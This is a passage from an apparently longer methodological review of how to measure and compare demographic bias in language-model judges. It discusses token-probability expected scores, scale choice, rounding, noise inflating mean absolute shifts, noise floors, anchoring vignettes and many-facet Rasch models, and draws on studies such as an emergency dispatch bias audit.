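Newer work also favors expected scores, but not any particular scale. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tested small models with five scoring ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100. Expected scores matched human rankings better in most usable runs, but each range was best in at least one of 30 combinations of model and dataset.

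These studies measured whether a model put the better answer first. A bias audit also requires the size of the difference to be right. The formula printed in *TrustJudge* exponentiates the probabilities themselves and, taken literally, would turn an even split between 4 and 5 on a five-point scale into 3.3 instead of 4.5. Pulling scores towards the middle like this may have little effect on their order, but it would shrink the gaps between them.

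### Correcting for favoured numbers

Using expected scores doesn't remove a preference for particular numbers. If something unrelated to the applicant tripled the weight on 8 for résumé 2, the expected gap would fall from 0.70 to 0.33 even though the cue stayed the same.

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured such preferences by asking five small models for random numbers. A model with no preferences should give each number the same probability. They lowered the probability of numbers that came up too often, raised the probability of the others and calculated expected scores. The preferences differed between models, tasks and score ranges, so a correction calculated for one audit can't be assumed to work for another.

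When the random-number request included the task instructions, the average rank correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity rose from 0.62 to 0.72. Most of this increase came from Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while the other four models gained about 0.02 on average. For the helpfulness of chatbot answers, the average correlation hardly changed.

### When probabilities are hidden or unreliable

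Many auditors can't calculate expected scores for the models they most want to test. The OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user obtained probabilities from both models with reasoning switched off, but not when the answer had to follow a fixed data format. On Google's forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

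Even Gemini 2.5 Flash gives probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) assigned a probability of 0.00001 to any score missing from that list. This makes little difference on a scale from 1 to 5, but on a scale from 0 to 100 the list leaves out at least 81 of the 101 possible scores.

Reasoning before scoring causes a further problem. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that when three models reasoned before rating videos, nearly all the probability fell on one score. Wang, Zhang and Choi found a smaller effect when models wrote a brief explanation first. GPT-4o's typical spread on one benchmark fell from 10% of the scale to 4%. When the probability is concentrated on one score, the expected score is almost the same as the printed one. The model might have reached another score by a different line of reasoning,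 but the final probabilities don't show this, so an auditor has to request several complete answers, each with its own reasoning, and average the scores.

The probabilities may also be poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the model is right. Landesberg compared three measures of GPT-5's confidence when it chose between two answers: a rating from 1 to 5, the token probabilities and a probability that the model stated on request. The average calibration error was 0.27 for the token probabilities and 0.12 for the stated ones. GPT-5 wasn't giving scores in that test, but poor calibration could also distort a comparison of gaps. For example, squaring the probabilities for résumé 1 and rescaling them to add up to 1 would make the model look more confident and double the expected gap, from about 0.02 to 0.04.

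### Changing only the scale

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, measured how much the choice of scale affects a model's scores. They had GPT-5-mini judge the same 2,284 answers to maths, science, coding and general questions on 13 numerical scales, with the same instructions, and converted every score to a range from 0 to 100. Compared with the 0–5 scale, 14.2% of judgements on the other twelve scales moved by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20.

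Some of the scales were deliberately strange, such as 0.74–1.48, on which 24.0% of judgements moved by more than 10 points out of 100. Shifts of this size were less frequent but still common on ordinary scales, at 9.6% for 0–10 and 10.7% for 0–100 according to the published counts. Rounding to whole points on the 0–5 scale can move a score by at most 10 points, so most of these shifts need some further explanation. One is ordinary variation between runs, which Kim and colleagues did not rule out because they compared each scale with 0–5 but did not run 0–5 twice and compare the results.

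A model's preference for certain numbers can also create a gap. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave exactly 7.0, equivalent to 80 out of 100, in 58.5% of cases. On the 0–5 scale, it gave the maximum, equivalent to 100, in 78.9% of cases. Telling the model to use the maximum for a perfect answer largely solved this for maths problems, where the share of judgements that moved by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. For open-ended questions, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

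The effect also depends on the model. Switching the scale from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 moved 5.3% of judgements by more than 10 points for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Converting scores to a common range therefore doesn't ensure they mean the same thing.

Averages were more robust for ranking models. Kim and colleagues ranked eight models by the quality of their answers, and the order stayed the same on all six scales they tried, even though average scores fell by almost 10 points on some. This supports comparisons between models whose answers clearly differ in quality. It is weaker evidence about demographic gaps, which are often a fraction of a point. The study included no demographic cues, so it can't show how a change of scale would affect those gaps.

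### Rounding in published tables

Researchers round again when they publish their results. If a table gives one model a shift of 0.03 and another a shift of 0.02, the first seems to respond 1.5 times as strongly. But 0.03 can stand for anything from 0.025 to 0.035, and 0.02 for anything from 0.015 to 0.025, so the true ratio can be anywhere from 0.025/0.025 = 1.0 to 0.035/0.015, about 2.3. With one more decimal place, shifts of 0.030 and 0.020 would allow only ratios from 1.44 to 1.56.

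Subtracting rounded figures makes the uncertainty larger. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's gap of 0.003 is the difference between two rounded figures, so from rounding alone the true gap could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.004. Qwen3-8B's gap of 0.031 could be anywhere from 0.030 to 0.032, which makes it between 7.5 and 16 times as large as Llama's. Qwen's published gap is clearly larger, but "ten times" is only a rough figure.

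Auditors can avoid this by calculating gaps and ratios from unrounded data and rounding only the final result. Readers who have only the table can work out the lowest and highest gap or ratio that the printed figures allow. If the range for a ratio includes 1, they can't tell from the table which model had the larger shift. Even a narrow range accounts only for rounding, not for the uncertainty from testing a limited number of résumés.

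## What is lost when shifts are averaged into one bias figure per model?

An audit can produce hundreds of shifts, and auditors often rank models by each model's mean absolute shift. This figure can combine comparisons that measure different things, and a single test case can account for most of it. Random error also raises it, so even a model unaffected by any demographic cue will usually score above zero.

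### The emergency dispatch audit

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person's religious appearance, gender or race changes how urgently a model treats an emergency call. They wrote 15 calls, five for each characteristic, ranging from a woman asking shoppers for directions to a stabbing in a park. Each call had two versions that differed only in the demographic detail. They gave every version to eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, 30 times in English and 30 in Mandarin Chinese, varying the opening and closing phrases. Each time, the model chose one of five priority levels, which they numbered from 1 (no police response) to 5 (an immediate specialised response).

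Each model therefore has 30 results, one for each call in each language. Each result is the average priority of one version minus that of the other. Guey and colleagues averaged the sizes of these results and ranked DeepSeek as the most biased model at 0.269, followed by Claude at 0.221. Llama 4 Maverick came last at 0.033, and they report that DeepSeek's figure is 8.1 times as large.

They also warn against relying on this number, because "a single 'bias score' per model" would hide large differences in how models respond to each kind of cue. Their results by category show these differences.

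| Model | Religious appearance | Gender | Race | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.193 | 0.269 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.433 | 0.153 | 0.077 | 0.221 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 0.263 | 0.043 | 0.193 | 0.167 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.007 | 0.033 |

Claude ranks second overall, but its figure for race is slightly below the average of 0.082 for all eleven models. If the audit had covered only gender and race, Claude (0.115) and UI-TARS (0.118) would have had nearly equal figures.

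### Different comparisons in one average

For religious appearance and race, the audit compares a call that contains a cue with one that contains none, so these results are shifts. For gender, it compares a woman with a man, so these results are gaps. The overall figure averages 20 shifts and 10 gaps as if they measured the same thing.

In the race calls, the caller either describes "a Black man" or doesn't mention the man's race. No version describes a white man. When a caller reported being followed home, adding that the follower was Black lowered the priority by an average of 0.220 levels in English. Adding that he was white might have lowered it just as much, for example if any description of a suspect makes a call seem less urgent. There would then be no gap between the two groups. But Llama's tiny figure for race doesn't rule out a gap, because the words "white man" might have had a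 larger effect than "Black man" did.

Zhang and colleagues tested five models on questions about stereotypes and included both missing controls. Adding "Black" raised the models' F1 by an average of 0.102, "White" raised it by 0.025, and the neutral word "standing" lowered it by 0.008. An extra word alone therefore doesn't explain the rise for "Black". But the gap between the two racial labels was 0.077, about a quarter smaller than the shift for "Black".

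Averaging over languages also hides differences. The average size of the dispatch results was almost the same in English (0.133) and Mandarin (0.128), but the gender gaps were about twice as large in Mandarin (0.154 against 0.079), and the race shifts were about twice as large in English (0.109 against 0.055).

The figure also depends on which calls the researchers chose. Six of the 15 describe violence in progress, and nearly every model gave these the second-highest priority regardless of who was involved. The score shifts for these six averaged 0.015 in size, compared with 0.207 for the nine more ambiguous calls, such as loitering or an abandoned bag. If the audit had used only the ambiguous calls, it would have reported an average of 0.207 for the same models instead of 0.13. The ranking would hardly change, because every model's figure would rise by a similar factor, but the figures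 from the two audits would not be comparable.

### How much one call can matter

In one of the religious appearance calls, a man with a backpack has been standing near a monument for 30 minutes. When the caller's description included a sign that he was Muslim, Claude lowered the priority by 1.667 levels in English and 2.000 in Mandarin. The absolute values of Claude's 30 shifts add up to about 6.63, and these two account for 3.667 of that, or 55%. The other 28 average about 0.106. Without this call, Claude's average for religious appearance drops from 0.433 to 0.083, which is close to its figure for race.

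It would be unfair to leave the call out for Claude alone, since DeepSeek also lowered the priority by 1.533 levels in Mandarin. The published numbers limit what could happen if an analyst left it out for every model:

- DeepSeek would score between about 0.18 and 0.23, and UI-TARS between 0.12 and 0.18, so both would be above Claude.
- Grok, Mistral and Llama would score below 0.10, so they would stay below Claude.
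- The other five models could end up on either side.

Claude would therefore rank somewhere between third and eighth instead of second. The public data contain the answers needed to calculate its exact place.

Leaving the call out tests how stable the ranking is, but the shift on that call may itself be important. A police department considering Claude would want to know that a description of religious dress can lower a call's priority by two levels. An average of 0.221 shows neither this large shift nor the much smaller ones elsewhere.

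The bottom of the scale also limits how far a model's score can fall. Since the lowest level is 1, Claude's average must have started at 3 or higher in Mandarin and 2.667 or higher in English to fall as far as it did. Guey and colleagues chart the share of answers at each level for both versions of every call, so readers can check whether the models with small shifts had room for larger ones.

### Why dropping the signs turns noise into bias

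Suppose that a cue has no effect on a model, but that chance variation in its answers gives each measured shift an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Some shifts will be positive and others negative, and their signed average will be close to zero. Without their signs, they can't cancel. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected mean absolute shift is

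σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

as *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) explains for estimates in general. The model would therefore score 0.08 for bias, and a model with an error of 0.2 would score 0.16, although neither responds to the cue. Testing more calls doesn't help, because the average of 3,000 such results would still be 0.08. The auditor has to make each result more precise, for example by collecting more independent answers to each call.

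The distortion is largest when the true shift is small. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, describe the same problem in medical prediction models. They call it folding, because dropping the signs folds the negative half of the errors onto the positive half. If the true shift is e, the expected absolute value of the measured shift is

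σ√(2/π) × exp(−e²/2σ²) + e × [2Φ(e/σ) − 1]

where Φ again gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The formula gives these results for three true shifts.

| True shift | Expected absolute shift, error of 0.1 | Expected absolute shift, error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

A noisy model that ignores the cue (0.16) can thus look more biased than a steadier model with a real shift of 0.1 (0.12).

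Other summaries of bias have the same weakness. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six common ways to summarise differences between groups, including the gap between the highest and lowest group, and found that chance inflated all six. When they divided the same number of people among more groups, the apparent differences grew because each group's result was based on fewer people.

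Lum and colleagues propose a correction that uses squares instead of absolute values, because the average effect of noise on a square is easy to subtract. They subtract the average squared standard error from the variance between groups. The same idea works for shifts. If a model's shifts have an average square of 0.05, each with a standard error of 0.2, noise accounts for about 0.04 of the 0.05. On census data, Lum and colleagues found that a model's ability to identify high earners seemed to differ clearly between racial groups and between age groups. After the correction, they could no longer rule out that it was equal across the groups.

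Some of the dispatch results may be quite noisy. In English, MiniMax M2.5 lowered the priority of the followed-home call by 0.533 levels when the follower was Black. The published effect size implies that its answers had a standard deviation of about 0.70. With 30 independent answers to each version, the standard error of the shift would be 0.18, and chance alone would produce an average absolute shift of about 0.14.

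But the 30 answers may not be independent. Guey and colleagues set the temperature to zero and used each of ten pairs of phrases three times, so many answers may be near copies. If there were effectively only ten independent answers to each version, the standard error would be 0.31 and the average absolute shift from chance would be 0.25. However, both versions used the same phrases, which should cancel some of the error. Noise must also be small in the violent calls, where nearly all the results are close to zero.

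### When every group shares a baseline error

Noise in a baseline causes a further problem if an auditor subtracts that baseline from several groups' scores. Each measured shift contains the error in the group's own score and the error in the baseline:

measured shift(g) = true shift(g) + error(g) − error(0)

If the baseline is too low by chance, the model seems to favour everyone whose group is given, even though the baseline error alone causes the pattern.

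Medical researchers meet this problem when they compare several treatments with one control group. *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* describes a trial that compared a heart drug and an implanted device with the same placebo group. If the control group has k times as many patients as each treatment group, the correlation between the comparisons is

1 / (1 + k)

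With equal groups, the correlation is 0.5. *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials* warns that if chance results in a shared control group produce one false positive, others are likely. So an auditor who finds positive shifts in all ten groups doesn't have ten independent pieces of evidence.

Adding groups hardly reduces the error in the average shift when all the groups share one baseline. Suppose an audit compares 14 groups with one baseline, and each score, including the baseline, has a standard error of 0.1. The average of the 14 shifts then has a standard error of about 0.10, compared with about 0.04 if each group had its own baseline. Collecting more answers for the shared baseline usually takes less work than collecting separate baselines, and four times as many baseline answers would cut the correlation between shifts from 0.5 to 0.2.

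Gaps between groups don't contain this error. The dispatch audit also keeps groups from sharing the error, because it compares each call without a cue to only one version with a cue.

### Measuring the noise floor

An auditor can measure how much apparent bias a procedure produces when there is nothing to find. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) did this for audits that compare a model's bias in different languages. Kumar tested ten small open models on 362 English items, each with a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation. A score of 0.5 means the model finds both equally likely, and a higher score means it favours the stereotype. Kumar then had the items translated into seven languages and measured how far each model's average score moved from its English average, ignoring the direction.

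To find the noise floor, Kumar changed the wording of the items but kept them in English. Software translated them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, and the models scored the reworded versions. The difference between the original and reworded averages shows how large a gap can appear without a change of language.

Part of this distance comes from the limited number of items. If the changes in individual items have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n changes will typically lie

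σ × √(2 / (πn))

from zero even when there is no real change. With a standard deviation of about 0.20 and 360 items, that is 0.008.

The average distance between a model's English scores and its scores in other languages ranged from 0.010 to 0.034, while the models' noise floors ranged from 0.001 to 0.013. Only three of the ten models had a distance clearly above their own floor. Aya-Expanse-8B, for example, had a distance of 0.010 and a floor of 0.008. Qwen-2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B both had a distance of 0.034, but Qwen's floor was 0.013 and OLMo's was 0.004.

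A result near the floor doesn't prove there is no difference. Kumar also tested the signed changes item by item and found reliable drops in 28 of the 70 model-language combinations, but in none of the 30 comparisons with reworded English. To see what this test could miss, Kumar inserted shifts of known size. The test detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, but one of 0.02 in only 19%.

A noise floor is an estimate and can be badly wrong in a small sample. For the translations through German, the typical floor was 0.002 on all items but 0.030 on a subset of 92. Kumar attributes the higher figure to an unlucky choice of items. Subtracting the floor from a result is also a mistake. In the table of true shifts above, a shift of 0.3 with an error of 0.1 has an expected absolute value of 0.30. Subtracting the floor of 0.08 would reduce it to 0.22, even though noise added almost nothing.

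Audits that count changed answers need a noise floor too. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six models an identical set of 16 patient descriptions six to ten times. The models made decisions such as whether to admit the patient, and the researchers compared every pair of runs. Decisions differed in 2.5% of comparisons for Qwen3 4B and in 23.7% for Phi-3 Mini. An auditor who changed the patient's race between runs and counted the differences could conclude that Phi-3 Mini is more than nine times as biased as Qwen, even if race had no effect on either.

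Counting changed answers can also miss a real effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected share of changed answers equals the average of the floors with and without the cue (how often two answers to the same prompt differ), plus the square of the cue's effect on the probability of "yes". Suppose a cue raises this probability from 0.50 to 0.60. Answers with and without the cue will differ 50% of the time, the same rate as two answers without the cue. The count therefore shows no effect, even though ten more people in every hundred get a "yes".

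### Ratios of small numbers

A ratio between two bias figures is unstable when the smaller one is close to zero. Llama's 0.033 equals one answer in thirty moving by one level, and DeepSeek's 0.269 is about 8 times as large. If a different set of calls had raised Llama's figure by 0.02, the ratio would have been about 5, and if it had lowered the figure by 0.02, about 21. The difference between the two models would have stayed between 0.22 and 0.26 levels.

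The dispatch results support the conclusion that these cues changed DeepSeek's priorities much more than Llama's on these 15 calls. The noise floor would have to be very high to explain a difference of 0.236, and DeepSeek has the higher figure in all three categories. The results don't establish that DeepSeek is eight times as biased, because part of either figure may be noise and two thirds of the results are shifts, not gaps. For models in the middle of the ranking, even the order is doubtful. GPT-5.2, ERNIE and MiniMax are within 0.006 of each other, so their order could change if one answer in thirty moved by one level in six of a model's 30 results.

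### When the size without the sign is useful

A signed average can hide bias because opposite effects cancel out. In English, the religious appearance cue raised the priority of an abandoned bag at a subway station by an average of 0.385 levels across the models, but lowered the priority of loitering by 0.233. The signed average of these two effects is +0.076, while their average size is 0.309. For a police department, treating one Muslim man as more dangerous doesn't make up for treating a different call as less urgent.

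The sign of a shift can also be hard to interpret across calls. A higher priority may mean more suspicion of a suspect in one call and faster help for a victim in another. The mean absolute shift at least shows that the cue changed the model's answers, and an auditor can use it to decide where to look more closely.

In a similar case from Kumar's results, the average score fell from 0.536 in English to 0.506 in Hindi and 0.505 in Swahili, close to the neutral 0.5. A model also averages 0.5 if it strongly favours the stereotype in half the items and opposes it equally strongly in the other half. The distance of each item's score from 0.5, ignoring direction, averaged 0.12 in English and between 0.11 and 0.16 in the other languages except Hindi. Hindi averaged only 0.08 because its longer sentences diluted the effect of a single word, and this gap disappeared when Kumar scored whole sentences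 instead of averaging over their words. The models still had strong preferences outside English, but those preferences matched the English stereotypes less often.

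## How can the scores of different models be put on a common scale?

A gap of 0.2 points in one model is a larger bias than a gap of 0.1 in another only if a point means the same in both. A point can mean very different things in different reward models, the programs developers use to score a language model's replies during training, because the scores have no fixed top or bottom. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, had five reward models score sentences about people in 60 occupations, once with a female pronoun and once with a male one. Regardless of which version scored higher, the two scores differed by an average of 26.975 points in Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 in ArmoRM-8B.

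Ghazaryan and Dönmez treat such figures as incomparable because each model has its own scale, so they don't conclude that Eurus is over 10,000 times as biased. They also counted how often each version scored higher across a larger set of pairs. By that count, the most one-sided model was Skywork-8B, which scored the male version at least as high in about 73% of pairs. Yet its average difference, 1.253 points, was less than a twentieth of Eurus's.

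Models that score from 1 to 10 can't drift this far apart, but they can still use the numbers differently. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models questionnaires that large samples of people had also answered. Some statements indicate a trait ("I worry about things") and others its opposite ("I keep my cool"). The researchers describe an answer x as

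x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, and k is +1 for a statement that indicates the trait and −1 for one that indicates its opposite. The response bias, b, is a tendency to pick high or low numbers whatever the statement. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to both statements above. Half the difference between the answers is zero, so its trait is at the midpoint of 3. The average answer is one point above the midpoint, so b is +1. A person who answers 4 and 2 has a trait of 4 and no response bias.

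Across five personality traits, response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave every statement the same number. Ranking the models by their average answers would therefore mostly have reflected how each one tends to use the rating scale. The models were describing themselves, so these percentages may not apply to résumé scores.

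In a bias audit, b cancels out of the gap between two groups' scores if it is the same for both groups. An auditor who also wants to compare average scores could ask how suitable an applicant is in half the prompts and how unsuitable in the other half. Meyer and colleagues suggest that reversing the response scale for half the questions might also work, though they haven't tested it.

### What has to be the same

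Response bias and severity change a scale's offset by adding or subtracting the same number of points at every level. Compression changes its unit, so the same improvement in quality raises the score by fewer points. The spacing can also be uneven, so a year of experience might add 0.4 points to a score near 6 but 0.1 to a score near 9.

Correcting for severity, as Sunkavalli did with essay graders, fixes the offset but not the unit. *Small Changes, Big Impact* compares models by expressing each group's average as a percentage deviation from the model's mean, which doesn't correct the unit either. If models E and F from the compression example both averaged 8, their gaps of 0.60 and 0.18 points would become 7.5% and about 2%, even though both models rank the applicants in the same order.

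Psychologists call the necessary sameness measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the formal definition:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

F is the distribution of the scores X, ξ is the quality being measured, and g is the group. The equation means that at any given quality, the scores have the same distribution in every group. When comparing models, g is the model, so equally good résumés must get each score equally often from every model. A weaker form, metric invariance, allows models to have different offsets but requires their scores to rise equally with quality. This is enough for comparing gaps, because the offsets cancel.

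If g instead stands for the applicant's demographic group, the equation means that equally qualified applicants from different groups get the same scores. A bias audit tests whether this is true, so an auditor can't assume it. But one number can summarize the gap between groups only if better qualifications raise both groups' scores equally. Otherwise, the gap depends on how qualified the applicants are.

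Even metric invariance can fail between models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared four models that answered questionnaires as simulated people, and counted the questions whose link to the underlying trait was significantly stronger in one model than in another. When the models received only demographic details, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen 3.5 Plus differed on 5 questions, while gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4-Flash differed on 18. When they also received memories of the COVID pandemic, the first pair differed on none and the second pair on 23. Two models' scores may therefore be in the same unit under one prompt but not under another.

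Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply this requirement. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, notes that some consider strict invariance excessive, and that an established index of human values fails to meet it across countries. In an audit, a failure of invariance matters only if it is large enough to change which model has the larger gap.

### Anchors from survey research

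Survey researchers faced this problem when comparing people's answers. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election.

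The respondents also rated five fictional people on the same scale. One of these "anchoring vignettes" described a man without clean drinking water who can't vote, thinks nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When King and colleagues recorded where each respondent stood relative to the five vignettes, the order of the two countries reversed.

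Their simplest formula shows why anchors work. Suppose a respondent turns a true level μ into an answer y with a personal offset o and unit u:

y = o + uμ

Let two vignettes have true levels of 0 and 1. The respondent rates them z₁ = o and z₂ = o + u, so

μ = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

The subtraction removes the offset and the division removes the unit. For a gap between applicants a and b, the offset has already cancelled, which leaves

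[y(a) − y(b)] / (z₂ − z₁)

This depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that respondents use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. Vignette equivalence means that everyone sees the same level in each vignette, apart from random error. Models could violate the first assumption by marking anonymous anchor texts more strictly than texts by named people, and the second by disagreeing about how much better one anchor is than another.

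Some customers use only the middle, top or bottom of a rating scale. To correct for this, Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, estimated an offset and a unit for each person from the pattern of their answers, without anchors. In their customer satisfaction survey, the adjusted ratings were more closely related to what people bought. The documentation for *rscaleUsage*, software that fits this model, includes a warning against using it when each person has answered only a few questions. It is also hard, with this method, to distinguish a respondent who gives similar ratings to things they see as different from one who sees little difference between them. Anchors of known quality help to distinguish the two.

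Neither an offset nor a unit captures individual differences in the spacing between answers. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) measured how far apart people place neighbouring answers and found that the differences between people had little to do with their social and demographic characteristics. These differences may largely average out in a survey of thousands, but a comparison of two models has only two sets of spacings to average.

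### Gaps measured in qualifications

A bias audit can use a graded series of vignettes as anchor items, such as versions of one résumé with one, two, three and four years of experience. Every model scores every version with every demographic cue. The auditor then divides each model's demographic gap by the number of points that an extra year of experience adds to that model's score.

| Constructed example | Model K | Model L |
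|---|---|---|
| Average score with 2 years of experience | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| Average score with 3 years of experience | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| Points added by a year | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Gap between X and Y | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gap in years of experience | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Model K has the larger gap in points, but an applicant from group Y needs only half a year of extra experience to make up for it, compared with a full year in model L. L has the larger gap in years as long as a year of experience adds less than 0.2 points to its scores, so a moderate error in the estimate of what a year adds would not change the conclusion.

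A bias can be measured against the effect of a qualification. In the 2004 callback experiment in Boston and Chicago, a white-sounding name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years of experience. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) varied race, gender and education together, which would allow the same comparison for models. In prompts about hiring, credit and rental housing, 18 models rated each applicant from 0 to 100, and on average the ratings favoured women, Black applicants and people with degrees. The study averages the models in raw points, so models whose ratings shift by more points for the same difference between applicants count for more. Dividing each model's racial gap by the points it adds for a degree would remove that imbalance.

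The division assumes equal spacing, at least between the rungs in question. An auditor can avoid this assumption by finding the rung at which Y's score matches X's. If model L gives X 8.1 with three years of experience, and gives Y 8.0 with three years and 8.1 with four, Y needs one more year. That holds however much a step of 0.1 is worth elsewhere on the scale. Rounded scores make the match less exact, because several rungs may tie. King and colleagues had the same difficulty when people gave two vignettes the same rating, which left only a range of possible positions.

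Qualifications may also count differently for different groups. The working-paper version of the callback study, Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2003), reports that a better résumé brought 30% more callbacks for white names but a far smaller increase for Black ones. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* found that the model it tested weighed characteristics such as experience differently for different groups of freelancers, although these differences were smaller than the main effects of their qualifications. Suppose that X scores 0.2 points above Y, and that a year of experience adds 0.4 points for X but 0.2 for Y. An extra year for Y would close the gap, but so would half a year less for X, so the auditor has to specify whose experience changes when stating the gap in years.

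A more serious problem arises when a model gives little weight to the chosen qualification. If a year of experience adds 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.05, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.2. A gap of 0.1 points could then equal half a year of experience or an almost unlimited number of years. The model might give more weight to a degree or a skill than to experience, and the same gap might look small if it were measured in levels of degree instead of years.

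Checking whether models agree about the anchors is partly circular, because the check requires the common scale that the anchors are supposed to provide. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) faced this problem when choosing prompts that would be equally hard for models in every language. The researchers simulated data with known comparable prompts and tested whether their method found them. One simulation used estimates from the same anchors that were in question, and the researchers describe it as a check of self-consistency, not independent proof. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* gives methods for evaluating and choosing survey vignettes.

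### Many-facet Rasch models

Instead of relying on a few anchors, an auditor can estimate the quality of all the material and the severity of all the models together. Educational testers do this for human examiners with the many-facet Rasch model. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech. In terms of résumés, the equation is

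ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ(n) − δ(i) − α(j) − τ(k)

The left side is the log-odds that model j gives résumé n the score k instead of the next lower score on question i. The terms on the right are:

- θ(n), the quality of the résumé
- δ(i), the difficulty of getting a high score on the question
- α(j), the severity of the model
- τ(k), the threshold for moving up to score k

Software finds the values that best reproduce all the observed scores. The models need to have scored the same résumés, or at least overlapping sets. If one model scored only résumés that no other model scored, its low scores could mean either that the model is severe or that the applicants are weak.

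To measure bias, the auditor adds a term for each combination of model and demographic group. With a single question, δ(i) drops out:

ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ(n) − α(j) − τ(k) − β(j, g)

A positive β(j, g) means that model j is more severe than usual towards group g. The gap between groups a and b is β(j, b) − β(j, a), in log-odds. Any shift common to all groups becomes part of α(j), so it drops out here too.

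The Rasch model handles ceilings better than raw points do. For example, a résumé of quality 0 might be scored on a scale from 1 to 5 with thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, by two models that each favour X over Y by 0.4 in log-odds. If the first model has a severity of 0, its scores average about 3 and the gap between X and Y is 0.37 points. If the second is more lenient, with a severity of −3, its scores average about 4.8 and the gap is only 0.08 points. The Rasch model would recover the same 0.4 from both if its assumptions hold.

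Sachdeva and Boudol estimated 126 of these group terms, one for each combination of 14 identity groups and nine models, and 82 were significant. Even if the significance threshold were 10%, chance would produce only about 13. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the equation predicted without the group term, and they generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than it predicted.

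However, these terms don't directly measure unequal treatment. The researchers fixed the hatefulness of each comment at a value estimated from human ratings. If people had judged comments about one group too harshly, a model that treated every group alike would still have a non-zero β for that group. The comments also differed between groups. An audit that gives each résumé every cue avoids both problems, because all versions of a résumé share the same θ(n).

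The standard equation also makes assumptions about the models. As *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out, it treats all raters as equally consistent, although they may not be. In the equation, an extra unit of quality raises the log-odds equally for every model. If model F compresses everything, the standard version will underestimate its demographic gap. Generalised versions can give each model its own slope, a(j):

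ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = a(j) × [θ(n) − α(j) − β(j, g)] − τ(k)

The β terms are then in units of résumé quality, much like a gap in years of experience. Like that gap, they are very uncertain when the slope is near zero.

Another assumption is that the models share the same thresholds. When Sachdeva and Boudol estimated thresholds from the models' own ratings, those for questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order, with some higher ratings having lower thresholds. The models still agreed well with each other on the violence question, so measuring agreement alone would not have revealed the problem. If different models use different numbers most often, giving each model its own thresholds accounts for the uneven spacing but requires more data.

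Severity can also depend on the prompt. When the researchers reversed the order of the ten questions, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of giving the next higher rating fell by a factor of 1.84. A severity estimated with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

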